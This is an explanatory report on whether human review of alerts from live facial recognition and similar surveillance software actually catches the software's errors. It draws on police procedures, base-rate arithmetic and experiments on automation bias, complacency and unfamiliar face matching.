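# Human review of automated alerts in public-space surveillance: what is required and whether it restores reliability

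## What happens between a camera's alert and a person's decision

Police forces, transport operators and schools use software that searches camera images and sound from public places for things on a list, such as a wanted person's face, a gun, a gunshot or someone on a railway track. When the software finds a likely match, it alerts staff. Laws and police rules often require a person to accept or reject the alert before anyone acts on it. This human review is meant to catch the software's mistakes. It works only if reviewers reject wrong alerts much more often than right ones, and if a rejection prevents any action on the alert.

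British police forces have published detailed procedures for live facial recognition, in which software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of images of people the police are looking for. Alerts from gun detectors and gunshot microphones go through much the same process, except that the reviewer looks at a video still or listens to a clip instead of comparing two faces.

### From the camera to the street

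The software finds each face in the camera's video, converts it into a template (a numerical description of its features) and compares it with the template for every image on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If a score is above a threshold that the police set, the software raises an alert. If no score is high enough, it deletes the face data at once.

BBC correspondent Sonja Jessup set off an alert in Walthamstow, north-east London, while reporting for *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*. London's Metropolitan Police had added her photograph to that day's watchlist of about 16,000 people to show her how the system worked. The software scored her face at 0.7, above the threshold of 0.64. Officers' handsets bleeped and showed her watchlist photograph and the picture the camera had just taken. Monitors in a police van showed the same pictures. Jessup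 had not yet reached the van or noticed the sign announcing the cameras.

The officers on the street apparently got that alert without waiting for anyone in the van to approve it. Immigration officers at British ports, who rely on police to run the equipment, work in series instead. Under the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), a police officer compares the images first and, on seeing a match, refers it to an immigration officer. If the second reviewer agrees, he or she sends a description of the person to a colleague, who makes the approach, establishes identity, nationality and legal status, and decides what to do. (European Union law makes a second confirmation compulsory for some face matches.)

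British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), which covers a pilot on the railways, also involves two people. A reviewer at the screen assesses and logs every alert, then an officer on the ground reviews it and makes the final decision on whether to approach the person. Under the policy, an alert alone cannot justify an arrest, search or detention. Officers should make further checks first, unless the person refuses to cooperate and the officer genuinely believes it is necessary to act before finishing the checks.

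Many alerts end in a short conversation. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes one such case at a deployment in Victoria, central London. An officer in the control van received an alert, and colleagues stopped a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions on him, not an arrest warrant. So a release does not show that an alert was false, and the number of arrests is a poor measure of how many alerts were correct.

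### What the reviewer has to work with

OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), guidance from a US forensic standards body, says an alert should contain the face from the video, the watchlist image and the details held with it. OSAC also recommends showing the full video frame, with bystanders' faces obscured, so that the reviewer can find the person in the crowd. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the national guidance for police in England and Wales, calls the reviewer's check "adjudication". The reviewer must allow for anything that could have distorted the score, such as a head covering, a face turned towards the ground, dim light, rain, or a weakness in the algorithm.

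The reviewer sees only pairs of faces that the software has already scored as similar. False alerts therefore involve people who resemble someone on the watchlist, at least by the software's measure, and who are much harder to reject than a random passer-by would be.

The reviewer and the officer on the street also have little time. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) defines recognition time as the average delay between a watchlisted person passing the camera and the alert. The reviewer's assessment and then the officer's final decision add to that delay. The College gives no figure in seconds but requires that an effective response still be possible before the person has moved too far. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, someone covers 28 metres in 20 seconds, which may be enough to lose them in a busy station.

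Getting better evidence uses up some of the time available to reach the person. OSAC describes systems that send the first image to score above the threshold, systems that follow the person and send the best image, and systems that attach a short video. The first image arrives soonest but may be poor. Waiting for the best one delays the alert, and a video takes longer to watch.

A reviewer who decides that the images show two different people rejects the alert, and the passer-by walks on without knowing about it. If unsure, the reviewer can keep the person in view on camera or ask a nearby officer to take a closer look before anyone speaks to them. If the images seem to match, the reviewer can send an officer to question the person and learn what the images could not show. British Transport Police warn that an alert should not automatically lead to an approach, though they generally expect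 officers to make one when the review and a risk assessment support it.

### The threshold, and what never reaches the screen

Whoever sets the threshold decides which passers-by a reviewer will see. A higher threshold gives fewer false alerts (alerts about people who are not on the watchlist) but more misses (people who are on the watchlist but trigger no alert). The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measures this trade-off for one product. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used video of 401 volunteers making almost 4,000 walks past police cameras in London and Cardiff. It ran the video once with the volunteers on the watchlist, to count detections, and once with a watchlist of about 180,000 images of other people, to count false alerts. This product's scores use a different scale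 from the 0.64 in Walthamstow.

| Threshold | Watchlisted volunteers detected | False alerts in the test | Expected false alerts with 18,000 images on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 people |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | fewer than 1 in 20,000 |

The last column depends on the size of the watchlist. If the list is a tenth as long, each passer-by has about a tenth as many chances to resemble someone on it, while the detection rate hardly changes.

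At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, about one in nine walks past the camera by watchlisted volunteers produced no alert. Reviewers cannot correct these misses because they have no alert to review. Police cannot count misses in normal operation because they do not know which wanted people walked by, so they estimate the rate by putting staff or volunteers on the watchlist and sending them past the camera.

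### Base rates and precision

The base rate is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, and it is usually tiny. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. A low base rate can make precision low, because even a very small error rate across a large crowd can produce more false alerts than true ones.

In an invented but realistic example, a crowd of 100,000 people includes 20 who are on the watchlist. The software detects 18 of the 20. It also raises 100 false alerts, about one for every 1,000 people who are not on the list. The College of Policing suggests keeping this rate below 1 in 1,000 for most deployments, which the system narrowly fails to do. Yet only 18 of its 118 alerts are correct, a precision of 15%. If the software raised one false alert instead of 100, precision would be 18 out of 19, or 95%.

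Both situations have occurred in practice. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, counted 175 matches from the Metropolitan Police's early use of the technology, starting in 2016, and 150 of them were false, a precision of 14%. For 2024–25, POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts were true, or 99.5%. The ten false alerts amounted to 0.0003% of faces scanned. The same system can therefore have very different error rates depending on whether they are calculated per face or per alert.

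### What a review changes

Two numbers describe a reviewer's effect: the acceptance rate for true alerts and the acceptance rate for false alerts. If there are T true alerts and F false ones, and the reviewer accepts a share *a* of the true and a share *b* of the false, then *a*T true and *b*F false alerts remain. Dividing one by the other gives a form of Bayes' rule:

odds that an accepted alert is true = odds before review × (acceptance rate for true alerts ÷ acceptance rate for false alerts)

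Odds here are the number of true alerts for each false one, and precision is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the reviewer accepts 95% of true alerts and 30% of false ones. Review then multiplies the odds that an alert is true by 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2. With 18 true alerts and 100 false ones, the odds rise from 0.18 to 0.57, and precision rises from 15% to about 36%. The reviewer spares 70 people a needless approach, but the police still approach 30 people by mistake, compared with about 17 wanted people they stop correctly.

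With one false alert, the same reviewer raises precision from 95% to about 98%. On average, the review now removes 0.7 of a false alert and discards 0.9 of a true match. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how one weighs a wrongful stop against missing a wanted person, but the gain is small, and a police force could reasonably ask whether to put the effort into checks after the approach instead.

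A reviewer who accepts every alert, or who rejects alerts at random, has a ratio of 1 and leaves precision unchanged, though random rejection also loses true matches. The acceptance rate for false alerts matters most. If the reviewer in the first example reduced it from 30% to 5%, precision after review would be 77%.

These calculations assume that nothing happens until someone approves the alert, which is what OSAC has in mind when it calls for a trained person to decide on every one. Another design lets the system act, for instance by sounding an alarm or locking a door, unless a supervisor steps in. The two designs give different results if the reviewer facing 100 false alerts is too busy to check more than half of all alerts in time. Where each alert needs approval, the unseen half are treated as rejected, so precision stays at 36% but the police lose more than half of the true matches.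 Where the system acts unless stopped, the unseen half are treated as accepted, so 65 false alerts lead to action instead of 30 and precision drops to 21%.

Automation bias means following an automated suggestion, or failing to act because there isn't one, despite other available information that points the other way. A reviewer who accepts a match between two visibly different faces shows this bias, as does an officer who ignores a wanted man he recognises because no alert came.

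Automation complacency means checking an automated system less closely because it usually works. For example, a reviewer who has seen forty correct alerts in a row might only glance at the next one.

When a reviewer accepts bad matches for either reason, the acceptance rate for false alerts rises towards the rate for true ones, and the ratio of the true-alert rate to the false-alert rate falls towards 1. Complacency, which psychologists have studied in laboratory experiments, is a particular worry with very precise systems, where a reviewer may see 18 true alerts for each false one.

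### Judgement, control and measurement

The gap between the two acceptance rates measures how well the reviewer judges, but not whether that judgement controls what happens next. The UK government's *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) presents the officer's check as a safeguard that makes a wrongful arrest "far less likely". But even an excellent reviewer in a van is no safeguard if an officer with the same alert on a handset has already approached the person, or if the rejection never reaches whoever is about to act.

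Not every evaluation measures the effect of human review. The National Physical Laboratory tested only the software. British Transport Police plan to record two false alert rates, one for all the software's alerts and one for those that remain after the reviewer has dismissed alerts as false. Dividing the second rate by the first should give the share of false alerts that reviewers accept.

The log is weak evidence of accuracy because the reviewer decides whether each alert is recorded as true or false. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a match to a wanted person, the log shows a false alert and the reviewer appears to have been right. OSAC acknowledges that recorded false alert rates may be too high for this reason. False matches can also be recorded as true. Big Brother Watch's observers saw people trigger alerts and walk on unstopped, and the police sometimes recorded those matches as true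 without further verification. OSAC would class an alert as "unconfirmed" when nobody has established who the person was. Rechecking the pictures would settle some of these cases, but British Transport Police, who set a 31-day deadline for the debrief, delete the watchlist and the face data from alerts within 24 hours of a deployment, except for material they keep under the rules on evidence and complaints.

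## Experiments on people who watch alarms and surveillance screens

Experiments can measure reviewers' mistakes in a way that police logs cannot, because the researcher plants the faults and knows whether each alarm is correct. Many early experiments concerned aircraft cockpits, where automation had shifted pilots from flying to monitoring. Psychologists have since run similar tests on baggage screening, drones and CCTV.

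### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software watched for system faults, and they had to catch any fault the software missed. The software's reliability stayed either low or high for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose software varied.

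*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on an experiment of this design with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, in which the pointer on one of four gauges drifted off centre. The steady software caught 14 of the 16 for half of its participants and 9 for the other half. A red light came on when the software caught a fault. If it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drifting pointer. The researchers warned all participants that the software was not completely reliable, but also told them to focus on steering and fuel.

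After the fourth block, people whose software varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of what it missed. People whose software was steady still caught few of its misses, although both groups had done well when they watched the gauges without help. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but still did worse than the other group.

Oddly, whether the steady software caught 14 faults or 9 made no significant difference, but 24 participants spread over several conditions are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the reliability level. The researchers had expected consistency to matter because they thought people form an early view of a device and stop revising it if the device keeps behaving the same way.

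Complacency also depended on having other tasks. In the 1993 paper, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. A reviewer who only checks alerts is therefore probably less prone to complacency than one who also answers the radio and fills in the log.

These participants were looking for things the software had missed, whereas a person reviewing a face alert has to decide whether the software has flagged the right person. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey covered both situations in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found that people using imperfect aids overlook problems the aid fails to flag and also follow its wrong advice. Both experts and novices did this. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. A police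 policy that tells officers to treat alerts with caution is one such instruction, so there is little reason to expect it to help much on its own.

### Alarms that people stop answering

People can also trust an alarm too little. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-and-eye task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

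Matching, or answering alarms as often as they are true, is a bad strategy for a person who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 of 100 alarms are true, someone who answers 25 at random will answer about 6 true ones and 19 false ones, and will make the right choice about 62 times. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75 times, and if missing a true alarm does great harm, answering all of them is better still. Like any random rejection, matching leaves precision unchanged, here at 25%, while three quarters of the true alarms go unanswered. Reviewers of camera alerts have pictures to look at, but one who has no time to study them could easily fall back on a guess about how often the system is right.

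The kind of error an aid makes affects how people use it. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), people flew a simulated drone while searching the ground below and monitoring for system faults. One group had no aid for detecting faults, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable, one with a low threshold that produced false alerts and one with a high threshold that produced misses. People whose aid gave false alerts were slower to turn to the fault display when an alert came. Those whose aid missed faults looked away from the ground search, presumably to check the systems themselves. The choice of threshold therefore influences where people look as well as how many errors the aid makes.

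An automated aid may be worse than none if its reliability is too low. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments in 2007 and put the threshold at about 70% correct. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) analyzed 12 studies more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration and estimated 65%. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, which is too wide to base a purchasing rule on.

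A bigger difficulty in applying either number to cameras is that "correct" here includes every occasion on which the software rightly gave no alert. In the earlier example of a crowd of 100,000, the software classifies 99.9% of people correctly, but only 15% of its alerts are correct. Rein and colleagues had the same problem when assessing software that warns air traffic controllers that two aircraft may come too close. The software comfortably passed their 65% mark if they credited it for a large set of harmless pairs of aircraft, and failed if they did not. They also could not find a minimum acceptable precision, because precision had no statistically reliable relationship with how much the aid helped.

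### Rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching simulated luggage missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did, according to figures quoted in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014).

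*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual explanation, which comes from signal detection theory. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell targets from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. When targets become rare, people demand more evidence and may also give up the search sooner, but their sensitivity hardly changes.

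Some of this is sensible. In the standard version of the theory, the evidence for targets and for non-targets follows two overlapping bell curves, and *d′* is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. If a share *p* of images contain a target, the criterion that gives the fewest errors overall is

*c* = ln((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) ÷ *d′*

measured from the midpoint between the peaks. For a searcher with a *d′* of 2, half the images containing targets gives a *c* of 0. The searcher then misses 16% of targets and wrongly reports one in 16% of the empty images. If only 10% of images contain targets, *c* rises to 1.1. Misses jump to 54% and wrong reports fall to about 2%, but total errors drop from 16 per 100 images to 7. A searcher who cared equally about both errors would be right to make the change. A baggage screener shouldn't, because a missed bomb is far worse than an unnecessary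 bag search.

The kind of error a reviewer is likely to make depends on the software's precision. If nearly all alerts are false, true matches are rare, and the experiments suggest that the reviewer will reject too many of them. If nearly all alerts are true, as with the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, mismatches are rare. Reviewers would then need more and more evidence to call a pair of faces different, and would accept a larger share of false alerts. This is a prediction from other tasks, and nobody has measured it in those police vans.

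The effect may depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe several tasks, including one on matching unfamiliar faces, in which it appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead started to count doubtful cases as examples of the rare category. Reviewers in the field get uneven feedback. If they accept an alert, an officer may stop the person and find out who it is, but if they reject it, they usually never learn whether they were right. It isn't clear whether this would make them more or less likely to accept doubtful alerts.

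Experienced radiologists and airport security officers miss rare targets much as novices do. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, but according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Those bursts also increased false alarms.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success. They asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of trials. They added 50 test trials with feedback to a run of 250 ordinary ones. The students then found more of the real targets and made hardly any more false alarms. They also searched a little longer before answering that there was no T, an average of 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. It made no difference whether the test trials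 came in one block or were scattered through the run.

In later experiments the students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit was mainly for the letter that appeared more often in the test trials. Airports already insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images, mostly to train and monitor staff. Face-alert systems could similarly include an occasional planted pair of similar-looking strangers. Supervisors could then directly measure how often reviewers accept false alerts, which they cannot do from the logs. The planted pairs might also make reviewers better at noticing mismatches, though Becker's results suggest that the pairs would have to look like the software's real mistakes.

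### Watching the screens

Before software could raise alerts, CCTV operators had to spot incidents themselves, and many still do. *See no evil*, by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, reviews studies of control rooms where one person had to watch up to 50 screens or was responsible for up to 175 cameras. In laboratory tests, performance falls when people watch just four scenes at once. Operators cope by guessing where trouble is likely, so they may watch a young man in a hooded top and miss something more serious on another screen.

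Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, asked 42 full-time operators to look for four types of behaviour in a 90-minute video. The operators' performance as a group did not decline over time. The researchers then added 31 novices and split the operators into specialists and generalists, according to the kind of surveillance they did at work. Overall, the 73 participants detected only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. The novices' and generalists' performance declined during the video, while the specialists' performance held steady for the first hour and then improved.

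So some people can watch a screen attentively for 90 minutes, at least when their daily work resembles the test, despite the common claim that nobody can do so for long. But they can still miss a great deal while their attention remains steady.

Näsholm and colleagues compared 84 infantry personnel who regularly monitored CCTV with 87 civilians who never had. Participants watched a staged scene of an argument, an apparent drug deal and a bicycle theft, and described aloud anything suspicious. Part-way through, a woman walked into the background for nine seconds. In one version she put down a suspicious parcel, and in the other she was dressed as a pirate with a parrot on her shoulder. Overall, 66% of participants did not notice her. In the pirate version 79% missed her, as did 55% in the parcel version, although a suspicious parcel is something a security operator should report.

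Experience did not keep the soldiers from missing the woman. The participants were busy with the scene in the foreground. All 20 people in a pilot test found her when they knew what to look for, so she was not hard to see.

### Relying on the dashboard

An alert directs the operator's attention, so it can prevent this kind of blindness or cause it. The operator will probably see the parcel if the software flags it, but if the software flags the argument in the foreground, the operator has one more reason not to look behind it.

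Suppose software flags 80 of 100 incidents, and operators watching the raw video would find half of the other 20, about the rate in Donald's test. Together they find 90. If the operators start to assume that the alerts cover every incident, they find at most 80, and fewer if they wrongly reject some true alerts. The flight simulator experiments suggest that busy people gradually come to rely on alerts this way, particularly when the software behaves consistently. With live facial recognition, officers have little choice but to rely on the alerts, because no officer can memorise 16,000 watchlist faces.

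One possible remedy is to show operators the software's confidence level. Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013), in *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, built a simulated system that helped operators detect and track people and displayed different levels of information about its confidence. When that information was reliable, operators had a lower workload and more attention to spare for a second task. The researchers measured workload, reliance and performance on the second task, so the experiment is better evidence that reliable confidence information reduces workload than that it prevents mistakes.

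A confidence figure is accurate if, for example, about 90% of the alerts marked 90% are correct. Operators can then review high-confidence alerts quickly and spend more time on low-confidence ones. If the figures are too high, operators who work this way will rush through alerts that need closer review.

Similarity scores in live facial recognition are not confidence figures of this kind. A score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance that the person is on the watchlist, because that chance also depends on the base rate and the length of the watchlist. A match with the same score can therefore be more credible at one deployment than at another, and an officer looking at a handset has no easy way of knowing how credible it is.

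People can make poor use of an automated aid even when it gives a useful estimate of its certainty. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes an experiment in which people made yes-or-no judgements with an aid that gave both an answer and an estimate of its certainty. The aid was fairly good, with a *d′* of 3, but the people using it did poorly. Their performance was close to what the researchers' models predicted for the least efficient ways of combining two opinions, and they benefited less from the aid than people working in pairs benefit from each other, mainly because they gave the aid too little weight.

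### People and software together

People can trust software too much in one setting and too little in another, so a single experiment can support almost any view of human review. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, rather than tasks that involved creating something such as a text or an image. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better.

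The average does not transfer directly to alert review, because a reviewer works only on cases the software has already selected. Software might be far better than any officer at picking 20 candidates out of a large crowd and still be worse than the officer at spotting which of the 20 are wrong. The pattern in the meta-analysis suggests that whether the reviewer helps depends on who is better at this second task. The officer may also have useful information that the software lacks, such as the person's height or a conversation with them.

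A reviewer's ability may also change over time. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens to people's skill at checking when software does most of the checking. In the model, skill fades without practice, and an organisation pays for staff to practise. Better software makes additional human skill less valuable while the software is working, so the organisation pays for less practice.

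In Gan and Gan's worked example, an organisation with a relatively weak automated checker detects 86.8% of errors in normal operation and 75.0% when the checker first fails. With a much better checker, it detects 99.3% in normal operation, stops routine practice altogether, and detects only 21.5% when the checker fails. These numbers follow from their chosen assumptions. The example shows that the problem is possible, and that it could be completely invisible in test results from normal operation.

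The nearest real evidence cited comes from medicine. After several centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies, the detection rate in procedures without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so patients or other conditions may have changed too. Some industries require recent practice even without stronger evidence. US rules bar an airline pilot from duty without three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the previous 90 days, and reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter.

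A surveillance team could lose skill in a similar way if it stopped watching raw video, and the loss would show when the software failed or something appeared that was not on the software's list. Checking alerts still gives reviewers practice at comparing faces, but those who see almost no false alerts get little experience of rejecting them.

### From the laboratory to the control room

Most of these experiments use students or other volunteers on simplified tasks, and the results transfer unevenly, though the direction of the effects has held up fairly well. Experts show complacency and automation bias, professional searchers miss rare targets, and soldiers with CCTV experience overlooked the parcel and the pirate, as civilians did. Donald's specialists are the main exception, and their results suggest that experience helps most when the test resembles the person's normal job.

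We cannot infer the size of these effects in real surveillance from the experiments. For example, a 30% miss rate in simulated luggage screening cannot be converted into a miss rate for operators in a police van. In the 1992 flight simulator, a fault occurred about every 37 seconds, and the software left participants at least two to find in every ten minutes. *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance* (Marois, Lafond and Tremblay, 2026) cites an estimate that a surveillance operator in a local police station might meet one critical incident every four days. Incidents that rare could make inattention much worse than any two-hour experiment can show. But operators may also do better than participants, because they may have colleagues, training and a strong wish not to miss an assault, while a student who misses a letter T has nothing to lose.

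Testing in real control rooms is hard. At the operations centre of Quebec City's airport, Marois and colleagues tried a headset that tracks where operators look and warns them about neglected cameras. In an earlier simulation, the system had sped up people's visual search but had not helped them detect more incidents. Ten operators took part at the airport, four with the headset and six without, grouped by work shift. Because security rules prevented intervening while operators worked, the researchers could not stage incidents to see how many the operators would catch, and instead collected workload ratings and opinions about the tool.

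## Experiments on people who check face recognition matches

A person who reviews a face alert has to decide whether two photographs show the same stranger, a task psychologists call unfamiliar face matching. People can recognise their friends even in bad photographs, but they are much worse at comparing faces they don't know. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) gives typical error rates of 10–20% for good images taken in favourable conditions, and above 30% for images that vary as much as they do in practice.

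### Lookalikes chosen by software

In older matching tests, researchers picked the non-matching faces from a fairly small collection, whereas face recognition software picks them from a huge one. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on faces selected by the kind of system that screens Australian passport applications for fraud. The system compares an applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders and returns the eight most similar faces. Staff look for the applicant among the eight, because a match under another name suggests fraud. Police get a similar list from a retrospective face search, which compares a face from stored footage with a database.

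The researchers gave 36 students 300 lists of faces each. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. The software had chosen the other faces from more than a million passport images. The students answered correctly on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. A student who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% while missing every fraud.

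People wrongly picked someone from about 55% of the lists that did not include the applicant. Ageing cannot explain these mistakes, although it does make faces harder to match, and the adults' older photographs dated from almost ten years earlier on average. White and colleagues think the software made these lists hard, because the more photographs it can search, the closer the lookalikes it finds. In an earlier experiment, in which people chose the ten faces on each list, the error rate was 30%.

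Live facial recognition filters for lookalikes even more strictly. Choosing eight faces from a million selects one in 125,000. If 100,000 people walk past a camera connected to a watchlist of 16,000 images, the software makes 1.6 billion comparisons. If it raises 100 false alerts, those are the highest-scoring one in 16 million. These ratios are only roughly comparable, because a high score from a street camera may partly reflect bad light or an awkward angle rather than resemblance. The reviewer of a live alert also has an easier task in one respect, because they see one pair at a time and people make more mistakes with longer lists.

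Software and people do not always rate the same faces as similar. Carragher and Hancock compared an algorithm's similarity scores with how often people judged the same pairs correctly. The correlation was 0.56 for pairs showing the same person, but only −0.27 for pairs showing different people. Some of the different people whom the software scores as similar will therefore be easy for a reviewer to tell apart, which is the main reason to expect a human check to help.

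### Examiners and super-recognisers

White and colleagues then tested 24 passport staff who checked the lists as one of many tasks, seven specialist facial examiners who investigated suspected fraud, and 48 untrained people. Everyone had up to 18 seconds for each list. The passport staff were right 48.1% of the time and the untrained people 47.6%, although staff in that job checked about 60 lists a day. The examiners were right 69.1% of the time.

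The examiners did better because they chose fewer wrong faces. They wrongly answered "not there" about as often as everyone else. This pattern is useful for reviewing alerts, where what matters most is how often reviewers accept false ones. But even the examiners were wrong on three lists in ten, and seven examiners are too few to measure the group's ability precisely.

Length of service was unrelated to accuracy. Individual passport officers scored from 20% to 85%, so an employer could gain a lot by testing staff and giving the job to those who score well.

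Super-recognisers are people who are naturally exceptional at recognising faces. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven of them scored 76% on a test with candidate lists of this kind, compared with 69% for examiners and 46% for students. On a test with pairs of photographs that also showed people's bodies, the scores were 97%, 90% and 82%. The difference between super-recognisers and examiners was not statistically significant on either test, but a real difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. Ordinary face tests may not be the best way to find super-recognisers for police work. The tests in *Selecting police super-recognisers* use lookalikes chosen by recognition software, which resemble the false matches a police reviewer has to catch.

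Forensic examiners and super-recognisers also express their judgements differently. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022), both groups rated pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from "different" to "same". Examiners used the whole scale and agreed with each other more, while super-recognisers mostly gave highly confident answers. A reviewer who admits to being unsure can ask an officer for a closer look, so a police force that relies on super-recognisers may need to encourage them to use the middle of the scale.

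Whether training helps is less clear. Examiners receive more training than other staff, but they also work alongside specialists, get feedback and may have stayed in the job because they were good at it. White and colleagues could not separate these causes. They noted that nobody had yet validated the existing training guidelines, and that some recommended methods had failed to improve accuracy. Giving feedback on each answer and having groups judge faces had worked better. Ten years later, Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, still described the benefits of training as small and inconsistent.

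Expertise may also help less in a police van than in a laboratory. According to earlier research that White and colleagues cite, examiners' advantage is greatest when they have more time and high-quality images. People reviewing live alerts often have neither.

### Knowing the software's answer

The passport lists did not indicate which face, if any, was a match, but an alert does, because it appears only when the software has scored two faces above the threshold.

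Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how being told whether two faces match affects people's judgement. They recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the responses of 343, leaving out those who had misjudged photographs of celebrities. The volunteers rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label reading "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another person. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and the rest saw the opposite, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

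| Label | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 |

The labels shifted people's criterion for saying "same" but did not measurably change their sensitivity. *d′* was slightly lower with the "same person" label, but the difference was within the margin of error, and a measure that used all seven points of the scale barely changed. This is evidence against other researchers' suggestion that labels distract people from the faces, because distraction should have reduced sensitivity.

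It made no difference whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, even though 18% of the volunteers asked about other people's ability to identify faces distrusted it, compared with 8% of those asked about computers' ability.

Every alert amounts to a "same person" label. If police reviewers behaved like the volunteers who saw that label, they would accept 72% of true alerts and 25% of false ones. With the 18 true and 100 false alerts in the earlier example, review would raise precision from 15% to 34%. Precision would reach 40% if reviewers accepted alerts at the same rates as the volunteers who saw no label.

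Instructions may not be enough to make reviewers correct for a shifted criterion, though in principle they could do so by demanding more evidence. In a 2018 experiment by Fysh and Bindemann, labels were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. People were more accurate when the label was right and less accurate when it was wrong, even if the researchers had told them to ignore it. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the same work, participants relied on the labels more after a round in which every label was right and they got feedback on their answers. They then made more errors when wrong labels appeared. This resembles the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found in the flight simulator.

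Reviewers of live alerts also have to work fast, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people matching faces rely more on automation when they are under time pressure.

### Why the team falls short of the algorithm

The labels in the Maryland experiment were right only half the time. Modern recognition software is usually much more accurate, and often more accurate than the person checking it. Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments on people working with such a system. Participants judged 84 face pairs alone and then another 84 with the computer's answer on the screen. The researchers asked them to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong.

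The answers came from a simulated system. Real software had judged all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers reversed some of its answers to create errors. They usually chose the pairs closest to the software's threshold, where a real system would be most likely to fail. Each row below covers 38 to 53 people.

| Accuracy of the simulated system | What was different | People alone | People with the system |
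|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Showed "same" or "different" | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Also showed a similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | People knew its accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | People did not know its accuracy | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5% | Wrong only on pairs people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
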